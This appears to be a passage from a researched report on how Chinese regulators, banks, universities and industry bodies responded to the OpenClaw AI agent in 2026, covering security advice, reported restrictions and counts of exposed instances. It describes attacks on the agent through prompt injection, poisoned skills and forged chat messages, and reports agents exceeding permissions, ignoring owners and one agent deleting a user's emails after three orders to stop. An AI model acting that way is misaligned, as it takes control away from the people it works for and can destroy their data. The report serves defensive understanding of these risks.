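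Automated checks can do some of the remaining work. ClawHub's page for a Chinese configuration guide says in plain language that the skill contains no code and is safe to install, but that owners should review any settings it proposes before applying them. NVIDIA's instructions for people trying OpenClaw at its GTC conference recommended community-vetted skills from trusted sources and told users to review permissions. An ordinary user can follow this advice more easily than an instruction to review code, although a popular skill can still be malicious.

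### An agent that may not read untrusted documents

The NVDB's advice not to read untrusted documents could apply to the owner or to OpenClaw, because Chinese sentences often omit the subject and the NVDB didn't specify one. The academy's experts had told the owner not to browse unknown websites casually and hadn't mentioned documents. If the NVDB also meant only the owner, this is ordinary internet safety advice and does little about prompt injection, because the agent can still open the documents. If it meant the agent as well, the advice would rule out much of what people use OpenClaw for.

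Such an agent could not search the web freely, sort email from strangers, compare prices at unfamiliar shops or read job applications. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a Singapore government guide to deploying OpenClaw, lists research across several websites as an everyday use and replying to customer enquiries as a more advanced one, and both depend on text that other people wrote. Several uses in the NVDB's own scenarios, including processing documents and collecting market data, would at least need a list of approved sources.

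The agent could still work on its owner's material, for example by sorting files, backing up configurations, watching a server, turning notes into slides or checking the owner's camera for cats. Some people would be happy with that. But trusted sources can also contain text written by strangers, as when a colleague forwards an email or a familiar website has a comment section, so the owner would have to keep deciding what counts as trusted.

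The Rule of Two, mentioned in the previous section, suggests a less restrictive way to apply the NVDB's advice. Three of the NVDB's measures each limit one of the abilities that an agent should not combine. The ban on untrusted documents limits what it reads from strangers, restricted folders limit its access to sensitive material, and human approval limits what it can change. An owner could let a web research agent read anything if it runs in a virtual machine with no private files or valuable accounts. NVIDIA recommended a similar setup, with a clean computer and dedicated test accounts. Someone who wants help with tax records could give the agent those records and keep it off the web. The NVDB tailored its countermeasures to the four uses, but it gave the advice on untrusted documents to everyone and didn't say which measures an owner could relax after adopting others.

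### Where suggestions become prohibitions

The NVDB called the whole text "suggestions", and the six don'ts use *buyao*, the everyday Chinese word for "don't". The stronger word *jinzhi*, "prohibit" or "forbid", appears six times, always in the countermeasures for the four scenarios:

- using unapproved OpenClaw agents on a company's internal network
- unnecessary access across network segments, devices and systems
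- giving the agent administrator rights in development and operations
- access to sensitive folders by a personal assistant
- unnecessary internet access by a personal assistant
- dangerous commands by a personal assistant, unless the owner adds a second confirmation

Four of these describe settings, since an owner "prohibits" access to a folder by configuring the software. The other two concern what people do. The item on administrator rights repeats the third pair in firmer language, while the ban on unapproved agents doesn't appear in the six pairs. The NVDB didn't say who should give the approval. In a private company it would presumably be the management or the IT department, so in practice employers should stop staff from bringing in their own agents. The trading scenario contains no prohibition, although a mistake there could cost the most money.

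English-language coverage made the don'ts sound stricter than they were. Tom's Hardware listed several of them as "prohibited practices" but did not mention the ban on unapproved agents in company networks, the closest the text comes to a real prohibition. The academy's experts had been harsher than the NVDB on some of the same points. They said users were "strictly forbidden" to deploy OpenClaw with an administrator account and must "absolutely not" expose it to the internet. A day later, the NVDB changed the first rule to a plain "don't" and made an exception to the second for encrypted remote access.

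In July, the NVDB used more urgent language about a different agent, Claude Code. Its alert, carried in Eastmoney's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026), alleged that certain versions sent users' location and identity data to a remote server without consent, and recommended that users uninstall those versions immediately or upgrade. This was still only a recommendation, but it left users much less room to carry on as before. The March text has no deadline or penalty, and outside the scenarios its firmest demand is to take an exposed instance offline at once.

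The sixth pair also lists party and government bodies among the users who can protect OpenClaw with security tools and antivirus software. The NVDB was advising state offices on running OpenClaw safely in the same week that, according to press reports, the authorities were telling them not to install it.

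## The instruction to government agencies, state enterprises and banks

On 11 March, the day the NVDB published its advice, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Newspapers in several countries reprinted the story, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). The authorities did not publish the notices, so public knowledge of them comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and Reuters.

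### What the notices covered

The notices varied in strictness. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), which carries the long version of Bloomberg's story, reports that some barred certain employees, including some at state banks and government agencies, from installing OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones using their employer's network. Others only required staff to get approval before using it. Several recipients also had to tell their superiors if they had already installed the software, for security checks and "possible removal", so some might have been allowed to keep it.

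Reuters then found two sources of its own. One said regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a government agency, said the agency had not banned the software outright but had warned staff about the risks and advised them not to install it.

| Reported instruction | Who reported it, and on what basis |
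|---|---|
| Don't install OpenClaw on office devices | Bloomberg, from an unstated number of people; Reuters, from two |
| Report existing installations for checks and possible removal | Bloomberg, from some of its sources |
| Certain staff may not install it on personal phones using the employer's network | Bloomberg, from some of its sources; one Reuters source mentioned "personal devices" more broadly |
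| The ban extends to families of military personnel | Bloomberg, from one person |
| Get approval before using it | Bloomberg, from its sources |

The rule on phones could apply only while a phone is connected to the office Wi-Fi, which would let an employee use OpenClaw on it at home, or it could apply to any phone that ever connects. The "personal devices" mentioned by the Reuters source might also include a home laptop.

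Employees could also use OpenClaw at work without installing it on an office computer. They could run it on a rented cloud server and message it from the office through an ordinary chat app. Any internal document they attached would then leave the office. A rule against installation would not cover this, but a rule requiring approval before use would. The notices may have addressed this in wording that the news agencies did not report.

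Bloomberg wrote of "OpenClaw AI apps" and "related apps", which suggests that the notices also applied to Chinese products built on OpenClaw. A bank that blocked only the original program would have left its staff with several alternatives. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, had launched an agent called MaxClaw in late February, and Tencent and Alibaba already had their own versions.

The claim about military families has the weakest support, since Bloomberg attributed it to a single person. Bloomberg didn't report which devices this ban covered or how anyone would enforce it. An employer can scan the computers on its own network, but usually not a laptop that belongs to a soldier's spouse. Such a rule is plausible because a family computer may contain photos, addresses and messages about postings, but that doesn't confirm the report.

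### Who sent them, and how good the evidence is

Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report when it published its first item on the story, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026). Its later article, which had two sources, therefore added evidence of its own, but much of the other coverage did not. Tom's Hardware, for example, relied on Bloomberg for the notices and cited the South China Morning Post only for the NVDB's guidance and the central bank's remarks on AI in finance.

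The notices very likely existed, although there are only two sources and some of the same people may have spoken to both news agencies. The accounts agree on the main point, and their details differ as one would expect if different employers had issued different instructions. It is much less certain how many state bodies received a notice, and Reuters called the extent of the ban unclear.

Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters named the office that started the process. Bloomberg attributed the move to "Chinese authorities", while one of Reuters' two sources mentioned only "regulators". Both asked for comment from the MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees state enterprises for the government, but neither body had replied when the stories appeared. These requests don't show that either body sent a notice, since reporters would naturally ask both about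 such a story.

It is also unclear whether there was one central order. In The Star's reprint, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), Bloomberg's sources wanted anonymity to discuss "a private announcement", while in the Taipei Times reprint (2026) they wanted it to discuss "private memos". All the versions could have come from a single announcement that each employer adapted for its own staff, or several regulators may have written to the bodies they supervise at about the same time. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* noted that the central government had issued no unified policy on OpenClaw, and described the government as tacitly allowing local experiments while remaining wary of the security risks.

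Bloomberg connected the notices with President Xi Jinping's treatment of data as a pillar of national security. It also suggested that Beijing feared losing control of a powerful technology, and mentioned the Communist Party's earlier campaign to rein in Alibaba and other internet companies. This was Bloomberg's interpretation, and the only motive it attributed to its sources was security.

### Why the coverage uses "ban", "warning" and "restriction"

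A reporter could reasonably use "ban", "warning" or "restriction" in a headline, because each word accurately describes part of what the sources reported. Some bank employees faced a ban, the Reuters source at a government agency had received a warning, and staff who needed approval faced a restriction but might get permission if they asked.

Headlines often left out the details that would have explained their wording. The Tom's Hardware headline said China "bans OpenClaw from government computers", but the article's first sentence reported only a warning not to install the software. ThePrint used "restricts" in its headline, but the line below said employees "are banned from installing OpenClaw on office computers & personal phones". That line omitted Bloomberg's qualification that this applied only to "certain" employees and to phones using the employer's network.

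The public warnings added to the confusion. In February, Shi and colleagues had only the NVDB's first warning to report, and said it was not an outright ban. In the second week of March, CNCERT's alert, the NVDB's advice and the news of the private notices all appeared within about two days. Citing both the alert and Bloomberg, heise reported that CNCERT had advised authorities, state enterprises and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices. CNCERT's public alert contains no such advice, but a reader of heise's article could easily conclude that a public document did.

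The notices as a group are best described as restrictions, because they include both prohibitions and requirements for prior approval. "Ban" is accurate for certain employees at some banks and agencies. There is no good evidence that China banned OpenClaw throughout its government, and these reports contain no evidence that it banned the software for the public.

### The notices beside the public guidance

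The NVDB suggested that party and government bodies protect OpenClaw with security software, which would be odd advice if they were not allowed to run it. The suggestion is easier to reconcile with the notices if the state sector needed permission to use OpenClaw but did not face a total ban. The NVDB also told companies to keep unapproved agents off their internal networks, and a notice requiring prior approval applies much the same rule to a government office. The strictest notices went further and left employees no approved way to use OpenClaw at work.

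The public advice did not become stricter after Bloomberg's story. Two days later, Xinhua's Zhou and Tang (2026) interviewed Wei Liang, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in *使用“龙虾”，一定注意这些！*. Wei repeated the advice that the academy's experts had given state television on 10 March. He asked users to learn and follow the rules for configuring OpenClaw safely, but didn't tell anyone to uninstall it.

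A government office has good reason to be stricter than a home user, even if it configures the software perfectly. The language model usually runs on another company's servers, so if an official asks OpenClaw to summarise an internal report, the report goes to that company, possibly abroad. Closing port 18789 and removing administrator rights don't change this. To prevent it, the office would have to run the model on its own machines or keep sensitive documents away from the agent, and the second option depends on every employee being careful every time. None of the sources gave this as the reason for the notices.

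China's internet regulator has also issued public rules for how the government uses AI models, which Georgetown University's CSET has published in English as *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. The regulator encouraged central, provincial and local offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and predicting events such as natural disasters. It also discouraged hasty adoption and urged lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them. An official who downloads OpenClaw because it is popular is doing more or less the opposite. The notices therefore fit existing policy fairly well, though the guidelines don't recommend or rule out particular models.

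Some local governments had already started OpenClaw projects of their own. The state-owned Southern Daily reported on 8 March, according to Reuters, that Futian, a district of Shenzhen, had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants' work. The week before, thousands of people attended an OpenClaw training session held by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission. Reuters could not establish whether the notices would end such projects. An agent that a district government builds and supervises poses a different risk from a copy that a clerk installs without telling anyone, so a rule requiring approval could allow the first and block the second.

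### What universities told their users

The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public institution in Beijing, gave its users a checklist for finding and fixing unsafe copies of OpenClaw. The checklist contains no ban. It has five items:

1. Check whether port 18789 is reachable from the campus network or another public network, and if so, restrict the Gateway to the local machine.
2. Turn on authentication, with a random token of at least 32 characters.
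3. Run OpenClaw under its own account with few rights, and limit its access to files, the network and system resources.
4. Replace all API keys, and keep personal passwords out of the configuration file.
5. Don't store or process sensitive information in OpenClaw.

The first item addresses a danger that warnings about the public internet may not cover. A student's laptop may be unreachable from outside the university and still accept connections from thousands of other machines on campus. UCAS explained the second item by stating that OpenClaw leaves Gateway authentication off by default, which may have been true only of older versions. Either way, the two settings work well together, because the token still protects the Gateway if the owner sets the wrong address.

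UCAS's last item would change how people use OpenClaw more than the other four. Its examples of sensitive information include campus logins, bank card details, email and social media passwords, and classified research data. A researcher who follows this rule can still have OpenClaw search published papers or write code, but can't give it an email password and have it sort the inbox. The checklist has no item on skills or prompt injection, so keeping sensitive information away from the agent is also its main protection against both.

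The checklist is undated, but it links to a Microsoft article of 19 February, so UCAS must have finished it after that, possibly before the notices went out. UCAS could also have issued a separate rule for its office computers. The checklist therefore doesn't show that UCAS ignored an instruction or was exempt from one. It does show that a public institution could respond to the same risks by asking people to secure their installations.

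Other universities were stricter, according to Blackwell (2026), in *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*. This article, on an academic jobs site, gets the date of OpenClaw's launch wrong, so its details need some caution. It describes these notices from 9 to 11 March:

- Central China Normal University prohibited installation on office servers and called for checks on public exposure and permissions.
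- Zhuhai College of Science and Technology banned OpenClaw from campus entirely, and ordered users to uninstall it and wipe its data.
- Anhui Normal University told people not to deploy it unless necessary, and barred it from networked campus devices that handled sensitive data.
- Jiangsu Normal University required isolated virtual machines or cloud servers, with no exposure to the public internet.
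- Wuhan University of Science and Technology banned private installations on campus devices and required approval for any use.

Only Zhuhai's notice is a total ban, despite the article's headline. NTD's *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* adds that Nanjing Institute of Technology ordered staff and students to uninstall OpenClaw from campus systems. NTD, a broadcaster founded by Falun Gong practitioners, strongly opposes the Chinese government, so it is a weak source on its own. However, the order it describes would be no harsher than Zhuhai's.

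Peking University held a lecture on OpenClaw and a session on ways of using it in March, according to *网信工作动态* (2026), a bulletin from the office responsible for the university's networks and cybersecurity. Neither event would have required anyone to install OpenClaw on an office computer, so the university could have held both while following a notice like the one Bloomberg described.

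## Warnings for finance and for industry

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center issued a warning for factories on 12 March, and the National Internet Finance Association of China issued one for financial firms and their customers on 15 March. The central bank used the phrase "proactive yet prudent", which readers of English-language coverage could easily mistake for China's policy on OpenClaw.

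### "Proactive yet prudent"

The People's Bank of China described its approach to AI in finance at its annual technology conference in Beijing on 11 March, the day the NVDB published its six dos and six don'ts. Tom's Hardware reported that the bank wanted the financial industry's use of AI "managed", and translated its approach as "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly". But MNI's *China Press Digest March 12* (2026), a summary of Chinese press reports, reported that the bank promised to "promote" the use of AI in finance. China Daily wrote in April that the conference had called for the "active, prudent, safe and orderly advancement" of AI in finance.

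"Advance" is much more likely than "manage" to be the right verb for what the central bank wants done with AI. The English adjectives probably translate *jiji wentuo*, a common phrase in Chinese policy documents for pursuing a goal actively but without taking undue risks. "Advance" means the central bank is asking banks to use more AI, at a careful pace, whereas "manage" sounds as if it is holding them back.

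The bank had taken a similar position earlier. At its 2025 technology meeting, it promised to promote large language models in finance (Global Times, *China’s central bank vows to promote applications of AI large language models*, 2025). In December 2025, Li Wei, the head of its technology department, spoke of advancing AI in finance in a "safe and orderly manner" between 2026 and 2030 (Jiang, *China's AI objectives for finance outlined at Beijing conference*, 2025). Half of the March phrase was therefore in use before OpenClaw spread in China.

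Tom's Hardware called the bank's remarks a "separate warning". By contrast, Jiang (2026), in *Lenders bank on smart tech for upgrade*, presented the same policy as support for banks adopting AI. The article cited a digital bank in Jiangsu province that had more than 90 AI applications.

The line under the Tom's Hardware headline broadened the phrase further: "AI should be managed in a 'proactive yet prudent' manner." That line left out the financial sector, and the headline was about OpenClaw on government computers. The article gave the full context further down, but someone who read only the top would think China had adopted the phrase as its approach to OpenClaw, or to AI in general.

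The central bank's phrase "proactive yet prudent" describes how fast the financial sector should adopt AI, and does not help a bank decide whether to install OpenClaw. The closest thing to a motto in the OpenClaw guidance was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's "least privilege, active defence, continuous auditing", which describes how owners should run the software.

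### What banks and brokers did first

The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China warned its customers about OpenClaw on 10 March, according to a Yicai report carried by Coinlive. Most of its advice would apply to any unfamiliar app. The bank told customers not to grant access to contacts, photo albums and folders indiscriminately, never to type identity numbers, card numbers or payment passwords into unknown software, and to distrust offers of "AI stock trading" with guaranteed profits.

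Several bank employees told Liao and Chen that their internal networks already strictly limited access to agents such as OpenClaw, so the reported instruction to state banks would have changed little there. Brokerages had been more willing to experiment, and some of their quantitative trading and financial engineering teams were trying OpenClaw for organising data, writing reports and automating research on trading strategies.

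On 11 March, at least 20 brokerages sent staff reminders or notices that restricted installing OpenClaw, using it or connecting it to other systems, according to a Caixin report cited in GMT Eight's *“Lobster” Trio Retreats As Regulators And Brokers Intervene* (2026). GMT Eight presents the notices as a response to the NVDB's advice, but the NVDB only published that advice that evening. Many of the brokerages had probably acted before then, perhaps because of CNCERT's alert the night before, which listed finance among the critical sectors at risk. It is unclear whether teams already experimenting with OpenClaw had to stop.

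GMT Eight's *Banks have received risk alerts from regulatory agencies about "lobster" risks* (2026) reported on 12 March that unnamed regulators had also sent an alert to some banks. According to the alert, the initial version of OpenClaw had several vulnerabilities that could let an attacker get into a system, run code remotely and take sensitive data. The regulators told departments to check whether they were affected and to update promptly.

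That is milder than the notices Bloomberg described, since a bank needs to update OpenClaw only if someone there is running it. The two reports are compatible, because regulators may have sent banks' technical staff a routine notice about software flaws while other employees were separately told not to install OpenClaw.

### The internet finance association's alert of 15 March

The National Internet Finance Association is a self-regulatory body that Du (2026), in *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector*, describes as backed by the central bank. It published its alert on its WeChat account on a Sunday, according to MLex's *China industry body warns of security, fraud risks from OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). Zhou (2026), in *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector*, called the alert China's first OpenClaw warning specific to finance. The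 Industrial and Commercial Bank had already warned its own customers, but the association's alert addressed the whole sector.

The China Internet Finance Association advised financial firms not to install OpenClaw on devices that process client information, move funds, carry out risk reviews or execute trades. It also advised them to keep customers' financial information, transaction data and credit approval documents away from the agent, according to the English text in GMT Eight's *China Internet Finance Association releases "Risk Warning on the Application Security..."*. It wanted firms to include AI agents in their internal security management and train staff in the risks.

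Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) summarised this as a warning "against using" OpenClaw, which is somewhat too strong. A brokerage could follow the advice and still run OpenClaw on a separate computer to collect published company reports, but it could not connect that computer to its trading system. The association was stricter on this point than the NVDB, whose trading scenario allowed an agent to place orders under human review.

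The association gave consumers softer advice, asking them to be extremely cautious about installing OpenClaw on any device they use for online banking, share trading or payments. It advised those who installed it anyway not to let it operate financial services, to fix vulnerabilities promptly, to be strict about skills, and to keep identity numbers, account numbers and payment passwords out of it. It also said that running the agent can use a lot of paid tokens.

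Many people own only the devices they use for payments. To keep OpenClaw completely separate from their money, they would have to buy another computer or rent a server, and a rented server brings back the problem of internet exposure.

The first danger in the alert is that an attacker could use a vulnerability, prompt injection or a malicious skill to steal banking passwords or trading credentials and then move the money. CNCERT and the NVDB had already covered most of this, but the association went further on liability, record-keeping and fraud.

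Suppose a customer asks OpenClaw to watch a share price, and it buys 1,000 shares instead. The association wrote that AI's decisions can't be fully explained, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for an automated transaction. A better explanation would help, but it wouldn't settle who pays. The order reached the broker with the customer's credentials, so the broker would probably treat it as the customer's. The customer might blame the model's developer or whoever wrote a skill. The association called the legal position very uncertain and didn't propose a rule for dividing the loss.

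The association pointed out that OpenClaw stores what it handles in session logs and memory files, and may send data to another company when it calls a language model. If a loan officer asks it to summarise an application, copies of the applicant's credit record could remain in all of these places after the bank has finished with it. This is harder to avoid because CNCERT and the NVDB had both recommended full logs, which may contain customer data. Banks could solve the problem by keeping such data away from the agent, but that would rule out much of what a loan officer would want help with.

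China Daily's April article reported a related objection from industry experts, who said OpenClaw needs large volumes of training data. This is slightly inaccurate, because OpenClaw contains no model to train. But an agent becomes more useful as its owner gives it more information, so a bank that withholds customer data will find it less useful.

The fraud warning covers people who have never installed OpenClaw. Criminals could use the craze to sell fake "lobster" investment schemes, imitate financial institutions or persuade people to download counterfeit apps. They could also offer to install or repair OpenClaw and use the visit, or a remote connection, to take over the customer's device. The association told consumers not to trust anyone who wanted control of their device on that pretext, advice that beginners can follow without technical knowledge. The NVDB had given no advice on such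 installers.

Wang Pengbo, an analyst at the consultancy Botong Analysys, told Du that agents could cut costs by automating repetitive support work. Wang wanted traceable decisions, clear responsibility, stronger data protection, and compulsory human intervention with circuit breakers before agents entered core financial business. Several of these conditions depend on regulators or on the companies that build the models, so a bank could not meet them just by configuring OpenClaw well.

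### Later rules for financial firms

Regulators addressed some of these conditions later in the year, mostly through general rules on AI. In June, the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued guiding opinions on AI in banking and insurance, with 32 measures on subjects such as governance, data and risk management. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* lists some of the financial regulators' requirements, including approval by a risk control committee for high-risk uses and a ban on training models with personal information. In August, the central bank called for unified rules and standards for AI agents in payments, according to Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC’s Eye* (2026).

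In October, Sina's *【信报】信托业紧急“封杀”AI智能体* (2026) reported that several trust companies, which manage money and property for clients, had recently forbidden staff to upload internal files to AI agents. Regulators in several regions had earlier issued alerts about OpenClaw that mentioned bulk leaks of client data and mistaken trades. The internet finance association had recommended a similar rule in March, so at least some financial firms apparently went about seven months without having such a rule or stating it clearly.

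### The industrial warning of 12 March

GMT8 Press dated the industrial warning to 13 March, but Huanqiu had published the full Chinese text by 17:49 Beijing time on 12 March. The research centre addressed both state-owned and private industrial companies. It said companies were increasingly using OpenClaw in product design, manufacturing and maintenance, but gave no figures and described no accident.

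The centre identified three risks. OpenClaw could disrupt production by sending wrong commands, it could leak industrial secrets, and it could give attackers an additional way into a company's network. The centre recommended three measures:

1. In principle, don't give OpenClaw system-level access, which includes administrator rights and the ability to run commands. If a company really needs an exception, it should assess and approve it first, limit its scope and monitor the agent continuously.
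2. Put OpenClaw in a separate zone with no direct connection to the industrial control network, and keep its management port off the public internet.
3. Install the latest stable version and security patches, and use only signed extensions from trusted sources.

The centre also referred companies to the NVDB's six dos and six don'ts and to existing rules on protecting industrial control systems and classifying industrial internet security.

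### A wrong command on a production line

The centre was particularly concerned about operator stations, where staff watch and adjust production, and engineer stations, where they configure the equipment. Both can send instructions to controllers, the small industrial computers that run the machines.

For example, an engineer at a factory that bakes paint onto metal parts at 180°C might tell OpenClaw on the workstation to lower the oven temperature by 20 degrees for the next batch. If the model misreads this and returns a tool call that sets the oven to 20°C, OpenClaw runs the call because it has the right format. The workstation sends the new setting over the control network, the oven cools, and the paint stays wet. The factory has to throw away the batch and stop the line.

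The second measure prevents this by running OpenClaw in a separate zone with no connection to the control network, so a mistaken command can't reach the oven. But an engineer station needs that connection to do its job, so the factory would have to move OpenClaw to another computer. The agent could still suggest a temperature, and the engineer would enter it by hand. The engineer might copy a mistake too, but would probably notice that 20 degrees is too low to bake paint.

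The first measure would also stop the command if the factory followed it without exceptions, because OpenClaw couldn't run any commands. But a factory that wants an agent to adjust its ovens would ask for an exception. Permission to change the temperature would let the agent set it to 20 degrees as well as 160, unless somebody also sets a minimum. The third measure wouldn't help here, because the example involves no software flaw or malicious skill.

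The centre's wording reflects this difference. It prohibited system-level access "in principle", but called a direct link to the control network "strictly forbidden" (*yanjin*) and allowed no exception. This ban covers only direct links, so the wrong temperature can still reach the oven if OpenClaw saves its settings in a shared folder and the production software loads them automatically. A factory would need a person or an independent check between OpenClaw and the production software.

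The centre also warned that OpenClaw might ignore an operator's legitimate commands. In an office example, an agent kept deleting a Meta employee's emails after three orders to stop. If an agent controls an oven or a press, ignoring a command could injure someone, so the operator needs a way to stop the machine without going through the agent.

### Industrial secrets and a larger attack surface

A malicious skill could steal technical drawings or API keys. The centre added that OpenClaw might also cause a leak without an attacker. It could misinterpret a request, call an export or publishing function, and put confidential process settings on the public internet.

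Separating OpenClaw from the control network does little to protect drawings on an office server that the agent can read. Requiring signed extensions excludes some malicious skills, and limiting permissions reduces how much the agent can reach, but a design team that wants help with its drawings has to let OpenClaw open them. The internet finance association told firms to keep their most sensitive data away from the agent. The industrial centre's three measures include no such rule, so a company could follow them all and still have OpenClaw publish a drawing by mistake.

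Each exposed instance adds to the "attack surface", which is everything an outsider can try to break into. The centre wrote that attackers could use internet scanning tools to find exposed management pages, then try the more than 80 OpenClaw vulnerabilities already disclosed. It blamed the exposure partly on companies that leave the default network settings unchanged. That explanation fits early versions and OpenClaw's container images better than a standard installation.

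An attacker who takes over OpenClaw also gets a program that can run scripts, use tools and reach other computers. The centre warned that the attacker could use it to find other machines on the company's network and break into them. Patching closes known flaws, and keeping the management port private makes flaws harder to reach. For staff who need remote access, the centre recommended a company VPN, a zero-trust system that checks each connection, or a jump host, which is a guarded computer that staff must log in to first. A large manufacturer probably has at least one of these already, but a workshop with 20 employees may have none, and the centre didn't offer a simpler option.

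## Warnings from the police and state security ministries

The police ministry's notification centre published a warning on 13 March with far more statistics than CNCERT or the NVDB had given. Several of the figures are hard to interpret, and one percentage doesn't match the numbers beside it. The Ministry of State Security published a safety manual for users on 17 March that also covered disinformation and fraud.

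### Five risks and five recommendations

CCTV News published the centre's full text in *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* (2026). The centre listed risks and recommendations separately, so the table pairs each recommendation with the risk it fits best.

| Risk | The centre's explanation | Closest recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed architecture | Forged chat messages can get past identity checks, long conversations can change how the agent behaves, commands act directly on the operating system, and poisoned skills can infect many devices | Turn on authentication, with a strong password changed regularly |
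| Unsafe default settings | OpenClaw accepts outside connections without a login and stores API keys and chats in plain text | Run it only on a local or internal network address; protect any reverse proxy with a login, a list of allowed addresses and HTTPS encryption |
| Many serious vulnerabilities | Most are easy to exploit | Install from trusted sources, follow official notices and update promptly |
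| Poisoned skills | A large share of skills on ClawHub contain malicious code | Get skills from official channels, review installed ones and remove any that behave suspiciously |
| Uncontrollable behaviour | The agent may exceed its permissions, ignore its owner, delete or steal data, or take over the device | Allow only commands and permissions on a whitelist |

The first match is poor. A Gateway password keeps strangers out of the control page, but it doesn't stop a forged message sent through a trusted chat app or prevent a conversation from gradually changing the agent's behaviour.

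The whitelist is stricter than the blacklist the NVDB had suggested two days earlier. An agent that may run only listed commands can't get around a ban on deleting files by writing a script, unless the list includes a program that runs scripts. Chen's cat report needed such a program because OpenClaw wrote its own code for the task. An owner who wants an agent to work this way has to give up much of the whitelist's protection.

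The advice on network addresses also has a gap, since an internal address may leave OpenClaw open to other computers in the same office. The security company Sangfor says, in an analysis on Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's website, that OpenClaw broadcasts its presence on the local network. An intruder already on that network could therefore easily find every copy.

### How many copies were exposed

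The centre detected more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations online worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. It described the growth as explosive but gave no earlier figure. The Chinese installations were mainly in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Sichuan and Jiangsu, which the centre called areas dense in internet resources. If the centre located installations by internet address, the figures show where the servers were rather than where their owners lived. An installation run by a user in Shanghai on a rented server in Singapore might then have been left out of the Chinese total.

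The centre also gave a "public exposure" rate of 85% without saying what this was a percentage of. It is unlikely to mean 85% of all installed copies, since a scan from outside can't find OpenClaw on a laptop behind a home router. If it means 85% of the installations the centre detected, there were about 170,000 exposed instances worldwide, including almost 20,000 in China if the rate was the same there. The remaining 15% might be copies that respond to a scan but don't let anyone connect.

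The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 gave the same worldwide figure of 170,000 at the end of March, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026). The match could be a coincidence, or both figures could come from the same data. Other counts were much lower or higher. The first four counts in this table come from Sangfor's analysis.

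| Date (2026) | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | An independent researcher | Nearly 1,000 instances without authentication |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, a security ratings company | More than 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, another ratings company | More than 135,000 |
| Early March | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| 13 March | The notification centre | More than 200,000 active installations |
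| Late March | Qihoo 360 | More than 170,000 |
| Undated | Public monitoring data cited by Shanghai Jian Qiao University | More than 340,000 |

A scanner sends requests to a huge number of internet addresses and checks whether the replies look like OpenClaw's. It misses copies set to another port if it tries only port 18789, and it may miss old copies that still use the name Clawdbot or Moltbot if it searches only for "OpenClaw".

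Scans can also overcount. A total accumulated over a month may include the same copy several times, because rented servers sometimes change address, and may include copies that their owners have since deleted. A scan on a single day largely avoids both problems. Scans may also count some decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

SecurityScorecard's two figures may not be comparable. Its count apparently fell by 70% in a month when OpenClaw was becoming much more popular. Some owners had probably closed their ports, but a change in method or a wrong date in Sangfor's analysis seems more likely to explain most of the fall.

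The counts also mix different levels of danger. Of the 135,000 instances that SecurityScorecard found in February, Sangfor lists 12,812, less than a tenth, as open to attackers running their own code on the machine. In the March count, 63% had some kind of vulnerability. Most of the totals count an exposed instance with a strong password and current software the same as one with neither, though the first is much safer.

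The worst cases were instances with no authentication. In late January the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of them and checked several by hand. According to Sangfor, O'Reilly could read API keys and months of chat history, send messages as the owner and run commands with full administrator rights. So even if only about 30,000 instances were exposed, as Bitsight's count suggests, that would be a serious problem.

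### Whether the default settings open the Gateway

The centre wrote that OpenClaw by default listens on 0.0.0.0:18789, accepts connections from any outside address and requires no login. Cui repeated this in English without limiting it to particular versions. The claim conflicts with OpenClaw's official documentation, which gives a local address and a required token as the defaults.

Most of the conflict comes from differences between old and new versions. Sangfor's comparison lists 0.0.0.0 and no authentication as the old defaults. In newer versions, the Gateway by default listens only on the local machine and requires authentication. The textbook from Tsinghua University Press gives the local address but cautions that it depends on the version, deployment method and configuration.

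Sangfor blamed the open default for the 135,000 exposed instances without repeating its distinction between versions. Even so, the centre's description was probably out of date for someone who installed OpenClaw normally in mid-March, but it remained accurate for the many old copies still running and partly accurate for OpenClaw's container images.

A new copy can also be exposed without any change to its address. Some owners put a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests from the internet and passes them on, in front of the Gateway. If they leave out one setting, every request appears to come from the machine OpenClaw runs on, and OpenClaw treats it as a trusted local connection. Sangfor warns that a stranger could then get in without a password. The centre advised adding a login and a list of allowed addresses to the proxy, which helps with this problem, although the centre didn't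 explain it.

Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company QAX, put more of the blame on owners, telling Asia Times that many exposed their API keys, kept default credentials and left unnecessary ports open. Both explanations can be true, since a beginner who rents a server may open a port to make the agent work from a phone.

The centre's warning about plain-text storage was better supported. Sangfor called this an architectural problem that newer versions had not fundamentally solved, and noted that common password-stealing programs already searched for OpenClaw's files. In February, one of these programs stole a user's whole configuration folder, including the credentials for every connected service.

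OpenClaw 2.0 addressed some of these complaints at the end of August. CBINews' *OpenClaw 2.0发布* (2026) describes a masked entry field that keeps credentials out of the chat and away from the model, and a command that checks for network exposure. These changes would have helped many of the people the centre had warned more than five months earlier.

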